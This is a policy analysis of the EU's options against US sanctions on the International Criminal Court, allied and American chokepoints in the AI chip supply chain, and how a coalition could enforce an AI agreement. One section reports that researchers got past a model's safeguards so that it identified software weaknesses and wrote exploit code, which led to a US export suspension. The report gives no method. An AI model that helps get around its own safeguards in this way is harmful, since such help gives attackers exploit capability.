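Much of this is ordinary compliance by American companies, which are barred from serving anyone on the list. The Blocking Statute could do little about services that come from the United States. But a European bank that closes a judge's euro account is overcomplying or protecting itself against secondary sanctions, which is the conduct the statute is aimed at. The new European payment schemes would also be more useful here than in trade with Iran. A judge who cannot use Visa could still buy groceries with a European app if a European bank keeps the account open.

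The three Palestinian groups lost their YouTube channels as well as money. YouTube deleted the channels in October 2025, along with more than 700 videos, according to The Intercept. The groups had used the channels to publish material on alleged Israeli abuses.

### The Court's suppliers

The Court began preparing well before Washington listed it. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Court had paid its staff in advance for the rest of the year and was looking for other banks and software suppliers. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. Besides changing the software on staff computers, the Court also has to store evidence and protect communications with witnesses.

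In *US sanctions*, Anderson (2026) interviews the scholar Benjamin Thorne about the Court's attempt to rely less on American technology. Thorne thinks the US administration may see the Court as an "institutional pilot". If so, other international bodies have a reason to watch how the Court's suppliers behave. General License 14 eases the immediate pressure on software and telecommunications, but the Court remains subject to American control while it needs an American licence to read its email.

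Less is known about suppliers in the Netherlands. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of more than 2,500 civil society organisations, says it has documented overcompliance by European service providers, but its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) names no companies and gives no figures. The Coalition also warns that groups may stop filing briefs, supplying evidence or representing victims because they fear sanctions. These effects would be hard to count, since a witness or charity that stays away doesn't have to explain why.

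Money from member states would solve only some of these problems. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating as Kallas Calls Blocking Statute* (2026) notes that Japan, Akane's home country, was considering financial aid for the Court in early November. But the Court needs a bank willing to receive the money and pay its staff.

### Twenty months of requests

To protect the Court's European suppliers, the Commission could add the executive order to the Blocking Statute's annex by delegated act, as it did with the Iran sanctions in 2018. The Palestinian group Al-Haq asked for this in *Defending Justice* in April 2025, five months before the United States sanctioned the group itself. Belgium supported the proposal that year, and Slovenia raised it with EU foreign ministers in June, the month the United States sanctioned the Slovenian judge Hohler.

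The Commission did not act on these requests. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called for the statute's use on 6 May 2026. Akane also asked for it that year, and UN human rights experts did so on 28 August. France has joined the governments in favour, according to the Coalition. In the Netherlands, which hosts the Court, parliament agreed on the eve of the listing that the Court needed protection but was divided over using the statute immediately, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament united on protecting ICC against US sanctions* (2026).

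After the United States put the Court on its sanctions list, the Commission promised on 9 October to take any measures needed to let the Court work and to protect EU companies, according to Kommersant's *Евросоюз поддержит попавший под санкции США Международный уголовный суд* (2026). The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026) reports that a statement on behalf of the whole EU the next day called on Washington to reverse the decision but welcomed its readiness to talk. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies went further and asked for the Blocking Statute to be used immediately.

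The Commission's position has hardly moved since then:

| 2026 | EU position |
|---|---|
| 14 October | A Commission spokesperson says the EU is not yet ready to use the statute |
| 19 October | The Commission has discussed it with member states but has set no date |
| 20 October | Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wants all options kept open, including the statute |
| 9 November | Kallas calls the statute a last resort |
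| 4 December | Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, does not say whether the EU will use it |

After a meeting of EU justice ministers, reporters asked McGrath how far talks with Washington had progressed and whether the Commission was ready to use the statute. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he said that there was still room for diplomacy and that the EU had to prepare for every scenario, but gave no details on either point.

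He also pointed to a notice the Commission had recently published about EU companies continuing to serve the Court. Such a notice can show nervous suppliers that the EU wants them to stay, but it cannot forbid them to leave or give the Court a right to damages, because those rules apply only to laws listed in the statute's annex. European governments gave similar assurances about humanitarian trade with Iran, but these did not persuade the banks.

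### The case for using the statute

Duval wants the EU to act without delay but accepts that the Blocking Statute has had serious limits. He argues that it could work better this time because the companies that supply the Court with meals or electricity have much less to lose in the United States than the banks that traded with Iran did.

Suppose a caterer in The Hague earns €200,000 a year from the Court, has no American customers and would lose a business worth €5 million if OFAC listed it. It is better off keeping the contract as long as it thinks the yearly chance of being listed is below 4%. Using the earlier figures for Deutsche Telekom and Bank Melli, and leaving out any fine, Telekom would have cancelled if it thought the chance was above one in 72,000.

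The argument is sound for the caterer, but such a company might keep supplying the Court even without the statute. The caterer also needs a bank, and its bank probably has dollar business. If the bank tells the caterer to choose between its account and its contract with the Court, having no American sales no longer protects the caterer. The statute would forbid the bank from making that demand because of the sanctions, but the caterer would have to sue and prove that the sanctions were the bank's reason.

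The statute would matter most for companies with moderate American exposure, such as a regional bank, a Dutch insurer or a European software firm. They have a reason to stop serving the Court, but their possible losses are small enough for a fine or a lawsuit to change the decision. The Court also resembles customers that have benefited from the statute before, since it is in Europe and mostly needs services that a European judge can order a company to continue. Under the Bank Melli ruling, a supplier that cancelled soon after 9 October without a convincing commercial reason might have to prove that the sanctions were not its motive.

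The largest banks could probably still get the Commission's permission to comply with the US sanctions, because their American business would strengthen their applications. The Commission need not consider the listed party's interests, even though that party would be the Court, which the EU was trying to save. The Commission could still refuse on the ground that the Court's loss of its last bank would damage the EU's own interests, but that bank would then have to risk its access to dollars.

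In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) adds a timing argument to the supporters' case, urging the Commission to act before the licence expires. Because of the two-month objection period, the Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by early February 2027 for it to apply on 7 April. An act adopted then would miss that date if the objection period were extended in full. The European Parliament and the Council could shorten the wait by declaring that they had no objection, which the Parliament's committee chairs would presumably welcome.

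Waiting until April could harm the Court even if the act then took effect on time. The US licence allows companies to wind down their contracts now, and no EU law yet forbids them from ending those contracts because of the sanctions. If a payroll provider gives notice in January and leaves in March, the statute cannot easily bring it back. The Coalition therefore wants the EU to use the six months to protect the Court rather than wait.

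### The case for waiting

Adding the order to the annex would immediately subject some companies to conflicting laws. A Dutch subsidiary of an American bank would have to obey the Blocking Statute, and its parent in New York would have to obey OFAC. The conflict is small while General License 13 lets both lawfully continue serving the Court, but it becomes serious in April. European companies with large American sales would face the same choice as Total and Telekom in 2018, when most such companies chose the American market.

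The statute might also discourage new suppliers from signing contracts with the Court, as it may have done with Iran. This would hurt the Court just as it was trying to replace American technology and find other banks. The Commission could reduce the problem by combining the statute with state guarantees or a publicly owned bank for the Court, but these would take time to arrange.

The main official reason for delaying activation of the statute is hope for diplomacy. Rubio raised the American objections with the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, in November, and the Commission has contacted other member states of the Court. Activating the statute might end these talks or lead Washington to withdraw its licences early. This concern is reasonable because the licences currently protect the Court's suppliers better than any European measure does.

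It is less clear what the talks could achieve by April. The Coalition says the American demands include changing the Court's jurisdiction and dropping certain investigations. Changing the jurisdiction would require an amendment ratified by seven-eighths of the Court's members (110 of 125), which would not take effect until a year later. Governments cannot lawfully order the judges to drop a case. The UN Security Council could act faster by asking the Court to suspend an investigation for a year at a time, but European governments would have to explain why they had helped to shield suspects under American pressure.

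An extension of the licence is the most realistic result of diplomacy. It would keep banks and suppliers working with the Court for a while, but the Court would still depend on the US Treasury's permission, and companies would have no reason to make long-term commitments to it. On balance, it would be better for the Commission to prepare the delegated act now and adopt it by February if Washington has not lifted the listing. That would leave about two months for talks and still protect suppliers before the licence expires. The Commission may be following such a plan in private, but it has not publicly committed to one.

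The EU could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, though this would be harder. Kiel (2026), in *Intervention ohne Zielstaat*, presents the listing as a violation of sovereignty even though its target is not a state. But the instrument covers only pressure meant to obtain a decision from the EU or its member states. An explicit demand that they amend the Rome Statute might qualify, but pressure on the Court's judges alone probably would not.

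### Challenges in American courts

Americans who work with the Court have had more success against the sanctions than the EU. The first Trump administration issued a similar order in 2020. In January 2021 a federal court in New York stopped the government from enforcing it against four law professors and a legal organisation, and President Biden revoked the order that April. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked enforcement of the new order against two American human rights advocates. The judge found that the order appeared to restrict far more speech than the government's aims required, in breach of the First Amendment.

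These rulings protect the people who sued. They let an American lawyer advise the Court's prosecutors without risking prison, but they do not reopen sanctioned judges' bank accounts or remove anyone from the SDN list. A bank that wants to process the Court's payroll also cannot rely on an advocate's right to free speech.

DAWN and the Taxpayer Alliance Against Genocide filed a broader challenge in New York on 15 July 2026. Both had asked OFAC whether their planned work was legal and had received no answer. They want the court to stop the administration from using the order against Americans who support investigations of alleged US and Israeli abuses. DAWN says courts in several other cases have rejected the government's interpretation of the sanctions.

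MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the listed judges are also suing in an American court to cancel both their own listings and the executive order. If they defeated the whole order, the Court's listing would lose its legal basis, and European banks would have much less to fear. No European measure could achieve as much. But their case is harder to win than the advocates'. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so foreign judges in The Hague may need to show instead that the president exceeded the powers Congress gave him. American courts rarely question a president's claim of a national emergency, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 left the power to freeze assets intact.

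DAWN has also proposed that the Court prosecute the American officials responsible for the sanctions. Article 70 of the Rome Statute makes it a crime to intimidate or retaliate against the Court's officials, regardless of the offender's nationality, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The Court used the article in 2016 to convict the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates of corruptly influencing witnesses. It already had Bemba in custody, but it would need a member state to arrest Rubio or Trump. Trying to prosecute them would also be the kind of action against Americans that the sanctions are meant to prevent.

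## What the allies and the United States each control in AI supply

Besides raising tariffs, allies could pressure Washington by withholding supplies. Dutch, German, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies help make the chips that American AI companies use to run their models. Each of those countries holds a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that others must use and few suppliers control. The United States also holds several, and restrictions at some of them would take effect much faster.

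### From lithography machine to data centre

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that produce it, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. ASML also dominates the market for immersion machines, the previous generation, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan.

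ASML relies on suppliers that are just as hard to replace. Only Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors that guide the light in its EUV machines. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build the light source, which needs lasers from the German company Trumpf to heat droplets of tin to about 220,000°C, so that they give off the light. Germany and the United States could therefore each halt production of new EUV machines.

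A ban on selling new machines would work slowly. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and those already in factories would keep running. If a chipmaker with 100 machines expected to add 20 this year and couldn't, it would end the year with 17% less capacity than planned, but no less than it had at the start. A ban on repairs would work faster, because ASML's engineers help maintain the machines in customers' factories and learn some of that work only through experience.

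Before printing circuits, factories coat each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate the supply, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. Photoresist expires, so a factory could not stockpile enough to work without Japan for long. Japan has used such chemicals as leverage before. In 2019 it restricted exports of them to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026).

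The Taiwanese company TSMC, ASML's largest customer, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. In 2025 it earned roughly 70% of worldwide revenue from making chips to other companies' designs. If it stopped shipping, most deliveries of new processors would stop almost at once, because its Arizona factory is much smaller than its Taiwanese ones. But Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so it is probably the least likely of these suppliers to refuse.

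AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supplied about four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron supplied most of the rest. Without Korean memory, production of finished processors would fall sharply once stockpiles ran out. Micron could serve American customers first, but it could not soon replace the output of both Korean companies.

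The processors then go into data centres, many of which belong to American cloud companies. None of the suppliers can switch off a processor already running there.

### What Washington controls

American companies, led by Nvidia, design most AI processors. Even projects meant to reduce dependence on the United States use them. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The French AI company Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft as an investor and customer. If Washington stopped processor exports, these companies could keep using the processors they had but could not expand.

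Chip designers everywhere depend on specialized software from a few companies based in the United States. A ban on this software would delay their next chips without affecting those already in production.

Cloud services and AI models are easier to withdraw, because customers use them over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025. A hospital that loses its cloud account could be locked out of its records and software the same day, and moving to another provider could take months. The strongest AI models also come from American companies. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

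Allies cannot quickly close the gap with the United States in AI infrastructure. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU hopes to raise about €30 billion in public and private money for up to seven large computing centres.

The table compares the two sides. The times are rough estimates that assume companies hold ordinary stocks.

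| Supply | Who controls it | What a refusal would stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Netherlands, Germany | Growth in advanced chipmaking | A year or more |
| EUV repairs | Netherlands | Output from existing machines | Weeks to months |
| Photoresist | Japan | Printing of advanced chips | Months |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | New AI processors | Days to weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Most new AI processors | Weeks to months |
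| EUV light sources | United States | New ASML machines | Months |
| Chip design software | United States | New chip designs | Months |
| AI processors | United States | New data centres abroad | Weeks to months |
| Cloud services | United States | Customers' data, software and AI tools | Hours |
| Leading AI models | United States | Use of the best AI | Hours |

### The foreign direct product rule

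The United States can also restrict what allied companies sell to third countries. These companies normally need an American licence to export a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, but the Commerce Department can set a lower limit. Under the foreign direct product rule, the department can also control goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

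Suppose ASML sells a machine for €50 million that contains €5 million of controlled American parts. At 10%, the machine is below the usual limit, so ASML can ship it to China without a US licence. If the Commerce Department lowers the limit to 0%, ASML needs a licence. If ASML then replaces every American part, the department could still require a licence under the foreign direct product rule, because ASML makes its machines with American technology. The machines also contain chips, and almost every chip designer uses American software.

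ASML would risk its whole business by ignoring an American order, even with Dutch support, because it needs new light sources from San Diego for every EUV machine it builds. European companies could defy a similar American rule during the 1982 pipeline dispute because their goods were already finished.

### Who yielded over lithography exports?

Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling immersion lithography machines to China. Dylan, who led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments about the talks.

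In 2019 the Netherlands withdrew an export licence for an EUV machine bound for China, after its prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to adopt similar rules. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in November that the United States could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". In January 2023 the two governments reached an unpublished deal.

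| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences to export the most precise immersion machines |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands allows ASML to keep shipping until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States sets a 0% limit on American parts in some less precise machines for advanced Chinese factories |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two models |
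| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires its own licences for the less precise machines, so the American rule no longer applies to them |
| December 2024 | The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The Dutch gained something from the talks. American officials described their own October 2022 restrictions, which hurt American equipment makers such as Lam Research, as an initial concession to secure allied cooperation. ASML also had months to sell to China before the Dutch rules took full effect, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

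These gains were smaller than they looked. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the measures to slow Chinese chipmaking. The American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the additional licences soon after American officials learned of them. The interviews suggest that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure.

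Former American officials also said they could easily have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table". They said they held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because foreign companies might have redesigned their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Former officials have reason to present their restraint as a choice, but each Dutch restriction followed an American request or rule, which fits their account.

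The Netherlands therefore accepted limits on what ASML could sell, but gained some time. The case is weaker evidence about whether allies can penalize the United States, because the Dutch were defending sales to China and never threatened to withhold machines from American customers. It does show that ASML's monopoly on an essential machine was not enough to protect its exports.

American pressure has since increased. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of advanced machines for Chinese chipmakers (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match the American rules. If they refused, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to any machine with even one American component. The Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against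 the bill.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 allied governments saw how quickly they could lose an American AI model. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

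On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend both models for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Euronext reported that a US official had confirmed the directive.

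The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same weaknesses and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the risk, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern.

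The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic was training a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research.

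Allied governments objected but did not retaliate. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged the EU to reduce its dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said countries needed to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

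Allies also asked for better access to US models. At the G7 summit in France, representatives of several countries spoke to Lutnick about opening advanced models to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). At a lunch with the leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the lunch produced no binding result (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains that already included Japan and South Korea.

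The suspension was not an attempt to coerce allies, because Washington demanded nothing from them. The case would therefore probably fall outside the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. The controls ended after talks between the government and one company. One European criticism is harder to dismiss, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order sorted users by nationality rather than by the threat they posed, so it covered a French user with no criminal purpose but not an American criminal.

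The order also cut off Americans, which made it hard to maintain. If AI companies start checking users' citizenship, Washington could cut off all foreigners, or a single country, with much less harm to American businesses.

### Could allies combine their chokepoints?

The suspension revived the idea of pooling allied supplies. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a coalition of middle powers that would use its combined supplies to bargain for access to the best American models. Members might contribute Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. guywj concedes that ASML alone has given the Netherlands almost no leverage, but argues that a coalition would have more ways to withstand American pressure. It would also cost far less, guywj argues, than building a leading AI company outside the United States, which Anton Leicht estimates would cost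 $500 billion.

An AI processor needs Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory, so one supplier could hold up production by itself if it refused to sell for long enough. A second refusal would do little further damage, but it would help the allies politically, because Washington would have to retaliate against several countries at once and they could help each other withstand it.

Casteels objects that ASML's customers are mostly outside Europe. Less than 1% of its revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe in 2025. ASML has a monopoly wherever its customers are, but their location affects who a ban would hurt. Most processors for American AI companies come from factories in Taiwan and use memory from South Korea. A Dutch ban limited to factories in the United States would barely affect this supply, while a wider ban would hurt South Korea, which the coalition would need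 as a member.

Each EU state also controls its own export licences. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel see American dependence on Dutch cooperation as European leverage, but Casteels replies that the leverage belongs to the Netherlands and that the United States prefers to deal with one government at a time. The Anti-Coercion Instrument partly addresses this by letting the EU restrict exports by qualified majority. But the EU would first have to establish coercion, and the Dutch would bear most of the losses from a decision that others had voted for.

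The cost to the seller is a more serious problem for ASML than for the Korean memory makers. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling EUV machines, ASML would lose income at once, while its customers could keep producing with the machines they had. By contrast, suppose Korean companies sell $1 billion of high-bandwidth memory a week, and American companies put it into processors worth $5 billion. If the Korean companies stopped selling, then once stocks ran out, the American companies would lose five times as much in sales each week as the Korean ones.

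Even that advantage might not give the allies enough leverage. Dylan sets three conditions for leverage: the stronger country cannot easily replace the supply, it loses more from a cutoff than the supplier does, and the supplier can withstand retaliation for long enough. Korean memory chips may meet the first two. But South Korea could struggle to meet the third, because it relies on American troops to deter North Korea and its companies need American design software and customers. The Netherlands and Japan also depend on American protection. A coalition could compensate a company for lost sales more easily than it could replace a military guarantee.

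Using a chokepoint also encourages customers to find a substitute, as South Korea did after 2019. Replacing ASML would take much longer, because developing EUV lithography cost tens of billions of dollars. China, which cannot buy EUV machines, had built a prototype by December 2025 that was not ready for commercial use, according to a Reuters report cited by ORF Middle East. The United States would start from a better position than China because it already makes the light source. For some years, allies could therefore threaten to withhold machines, but carrying out the threat would give Washington a strong reason to end its dependence.

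Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation that allies want to avoid. It would rather both sides treat their mutual dependence as a reason for restraint. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that allies should be included in decisions because no credible system of export controls on leading AI models will work without the countries that control parts of the chip supply chain. This approach would harm allies less than a ban on sales, but it depends on an administration that wants their cooperation, as the American officials who chose not to use the foreign direct product rule in 2022 did.

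The United States could oppose even a defensive coalition. According to Brookings, Washington might attach conditions to processor exports and cloud contracts, or use security ties to discourage countries from joining. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organization, but the wording could also cover an allied coalition. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

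Speed may be the hardest problem for such a coalition, because Washington could withdraw models and cloud services in hours, while most allied refusals would take weeks or months to have an effect. Allies would have to prepare for that period before making a threat. Brookings recommends stockpiling processors, making it easier to move work between cloud providers, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Governments can download these models and keep running them whatever Washington decides, but the best ones are Chinese, and many allied governments would not trust them in a power grid or a hospital.

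## Could a coalition penalize the United States for breaking an AI agreement?

As of December 2026, the United States has accepted no binding international limit on how it develops AI, so a coalition of allies would first have to negotiate an agreement. Its terms would determine who decides whether a breach has happened and much of what the allies could lawfully do in response.

### What Washington has agreed to so far

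Most of the diplomacy has been with China. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Within a week, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

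Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) also reports a plan for minimum safety rules. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military commitment will work. American allies are not parties to that commitment, and it names no inspector who could report a violation.

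Two other accords from the autumn are less relevant than they sound. In September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to a Guardian report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). No other government signed it, so none can enforce it. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*). That accord concerns possible leaks and supply chain failures, and there is no sign that it limits what American companies may build.

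The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024. A state that signs a treaty should not undermine its purpose, but it is bound by the terms only after ratification, and the United States is not known to have ratified this one. Even if ratified, the convention would not limit AI training.

### Two designs for enforcement

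The most detailed draft of a stricter agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in Berkeley that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every intellectual task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the full text in November 2025. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

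| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |

Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the agreement. A country that suspects a violation can demand an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer within five days. A complainant unsatisfied with the answer can ask the Council for an inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of approval. After finding a violation, the Council can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions,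 or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

The Council needs consensus to approve an inspection, and the text does not exclude an accused member from the decision. The United States could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories or a finding against itself. Japan or the EU would have no vote unless the two founders admitted them.

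The draft does offer allies one way around the veto. Any party with credible evidence of a prohibited project may take Protective Actions on its own, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate against justified actions. But the draft lists trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans as steps that should normally come before Protective Actions, so the promise arguably doesn't cover them. An ally that imposed tariffs could therefore face lawful American retaliation, even though the treaty might protect one that sabotaged a data centre. Anyone adapting this text for allies should extend the promise to economic penalties.

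Scher and colleagues designed these terms on the assumption that the United States and China both want the agreement and will use sanctions to bring in reluctant third countries, not face sanctions themselves. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025.

A separate proposal for middle powers, countries that cannot win an AI race, assumes that the United States starts outside the agreement. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a country pursued more dangerous research, all members would respond together with stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

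The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada have roughly 29% of world GDP but only about 9% of world population, so they could not start this agreement by themselves. Adding India would close the gap. Without India or China, they would need a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Several of these countries have their own reasons to avoid a dispute with Washington, and none supplies the parts of the chip industry that American companies depend on most.

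Both designs face objections. Critics of the Berkeley draft say it leaves AI chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement could build a dangerous system before others reacted. Scher and colleagues reply that strong verification and political will should be enough, but they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. Critics also object that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in the hands of a few company executives would concentrate power far more.

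Barnett (2026), who works at the same institute, concedes in *The Closing Window* that leaders may be unwilling to commit to the penalties that deterrence requires. But he expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI industry will also be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible when the offender is a rogue third country, but less convincing when it is the United States, the coalition's main military protector.

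The middle-power plan might not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is close, according to the plan's own text. Such a superpower may accept enormous temporary losses, and even complete isolation, for a chance of permanent dominance.

### Legal grounds for a response

The two designs also differ in law. If the United States never joined the agreement, it could not breach it, so members of a middle-power coalition could use only measures that don't break any promise they have made to the United States. If it had joined and then breached the agreement, its partners would have more options.

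The coalition's first option is to suspend the agreement. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach is a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, or an unjustified rejection of the whole treaty. The other parties can then unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone. A single party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament does under a disarmament treaty. Breaking a limit on AI training would probably qualify, because each country accepts the limit only on condition that the others do too. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

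Suspension is a poor penalty, however. If Japan stopped observing the limit, Japanese companies could train larger models, which would add to the danger without penalizing the United States. The right to suspend would be useful only if the agreement gave the United States something to lose, such as guaranteed supplies of Korean memory chips.

Countermeasures allow more, because an ally could break an unrelated obligation, such as a promise to keep a tariff low. It is usually hard to decide who counts as injured. If an American laboratory exceeds a limit in Texas, no Canadian has yet suffered any damage. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles let any member of a group demand that a state honour an obligation owed to the whole group, but they leave open whether members that are not directly injured may take countermeasures. Governments that were not directly injured have done so,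 notably when they froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, but lawyers still disagree about how far this settled the question.

An AI agreement could largely avoid that dispute. The same articles treat every party as injured when a breach radically changes all the parties' positions, and disarmament is again the example. The drafters could state in the text that a violation of the training limit injures each party. Countermeasures still could not involve force. Bombing a data centre would need a separate justification in self-defence, and few governments would accept that a training run provided one.

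The United States might complain that retaliatory tariffs break WTO rules. The allies could invoke the WTO's national security exception, as the United States did to defend its 2018 steel and aluminum tariffs. It would be awkward for the United States to object to a defense it has used itself, though the allies have mostly opposed its broad reading of the exception.

The EU's internal rules are a bigger obstacle than international law. The EU can freeze assets or impose similar sanctions only if its 27 governments unanimously adopt a foreign policy decision under Article 29 of the EU Treaty. A government can abstain without blocking the decision, but a single vote against defeats it. The Council then adopts the detailed economic measures by qualified majority. Sanctions of this kind usually expire after six months or a year, and extending them also requires unanimity, so Washington would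 have repeated chances to persuade one member to block them.

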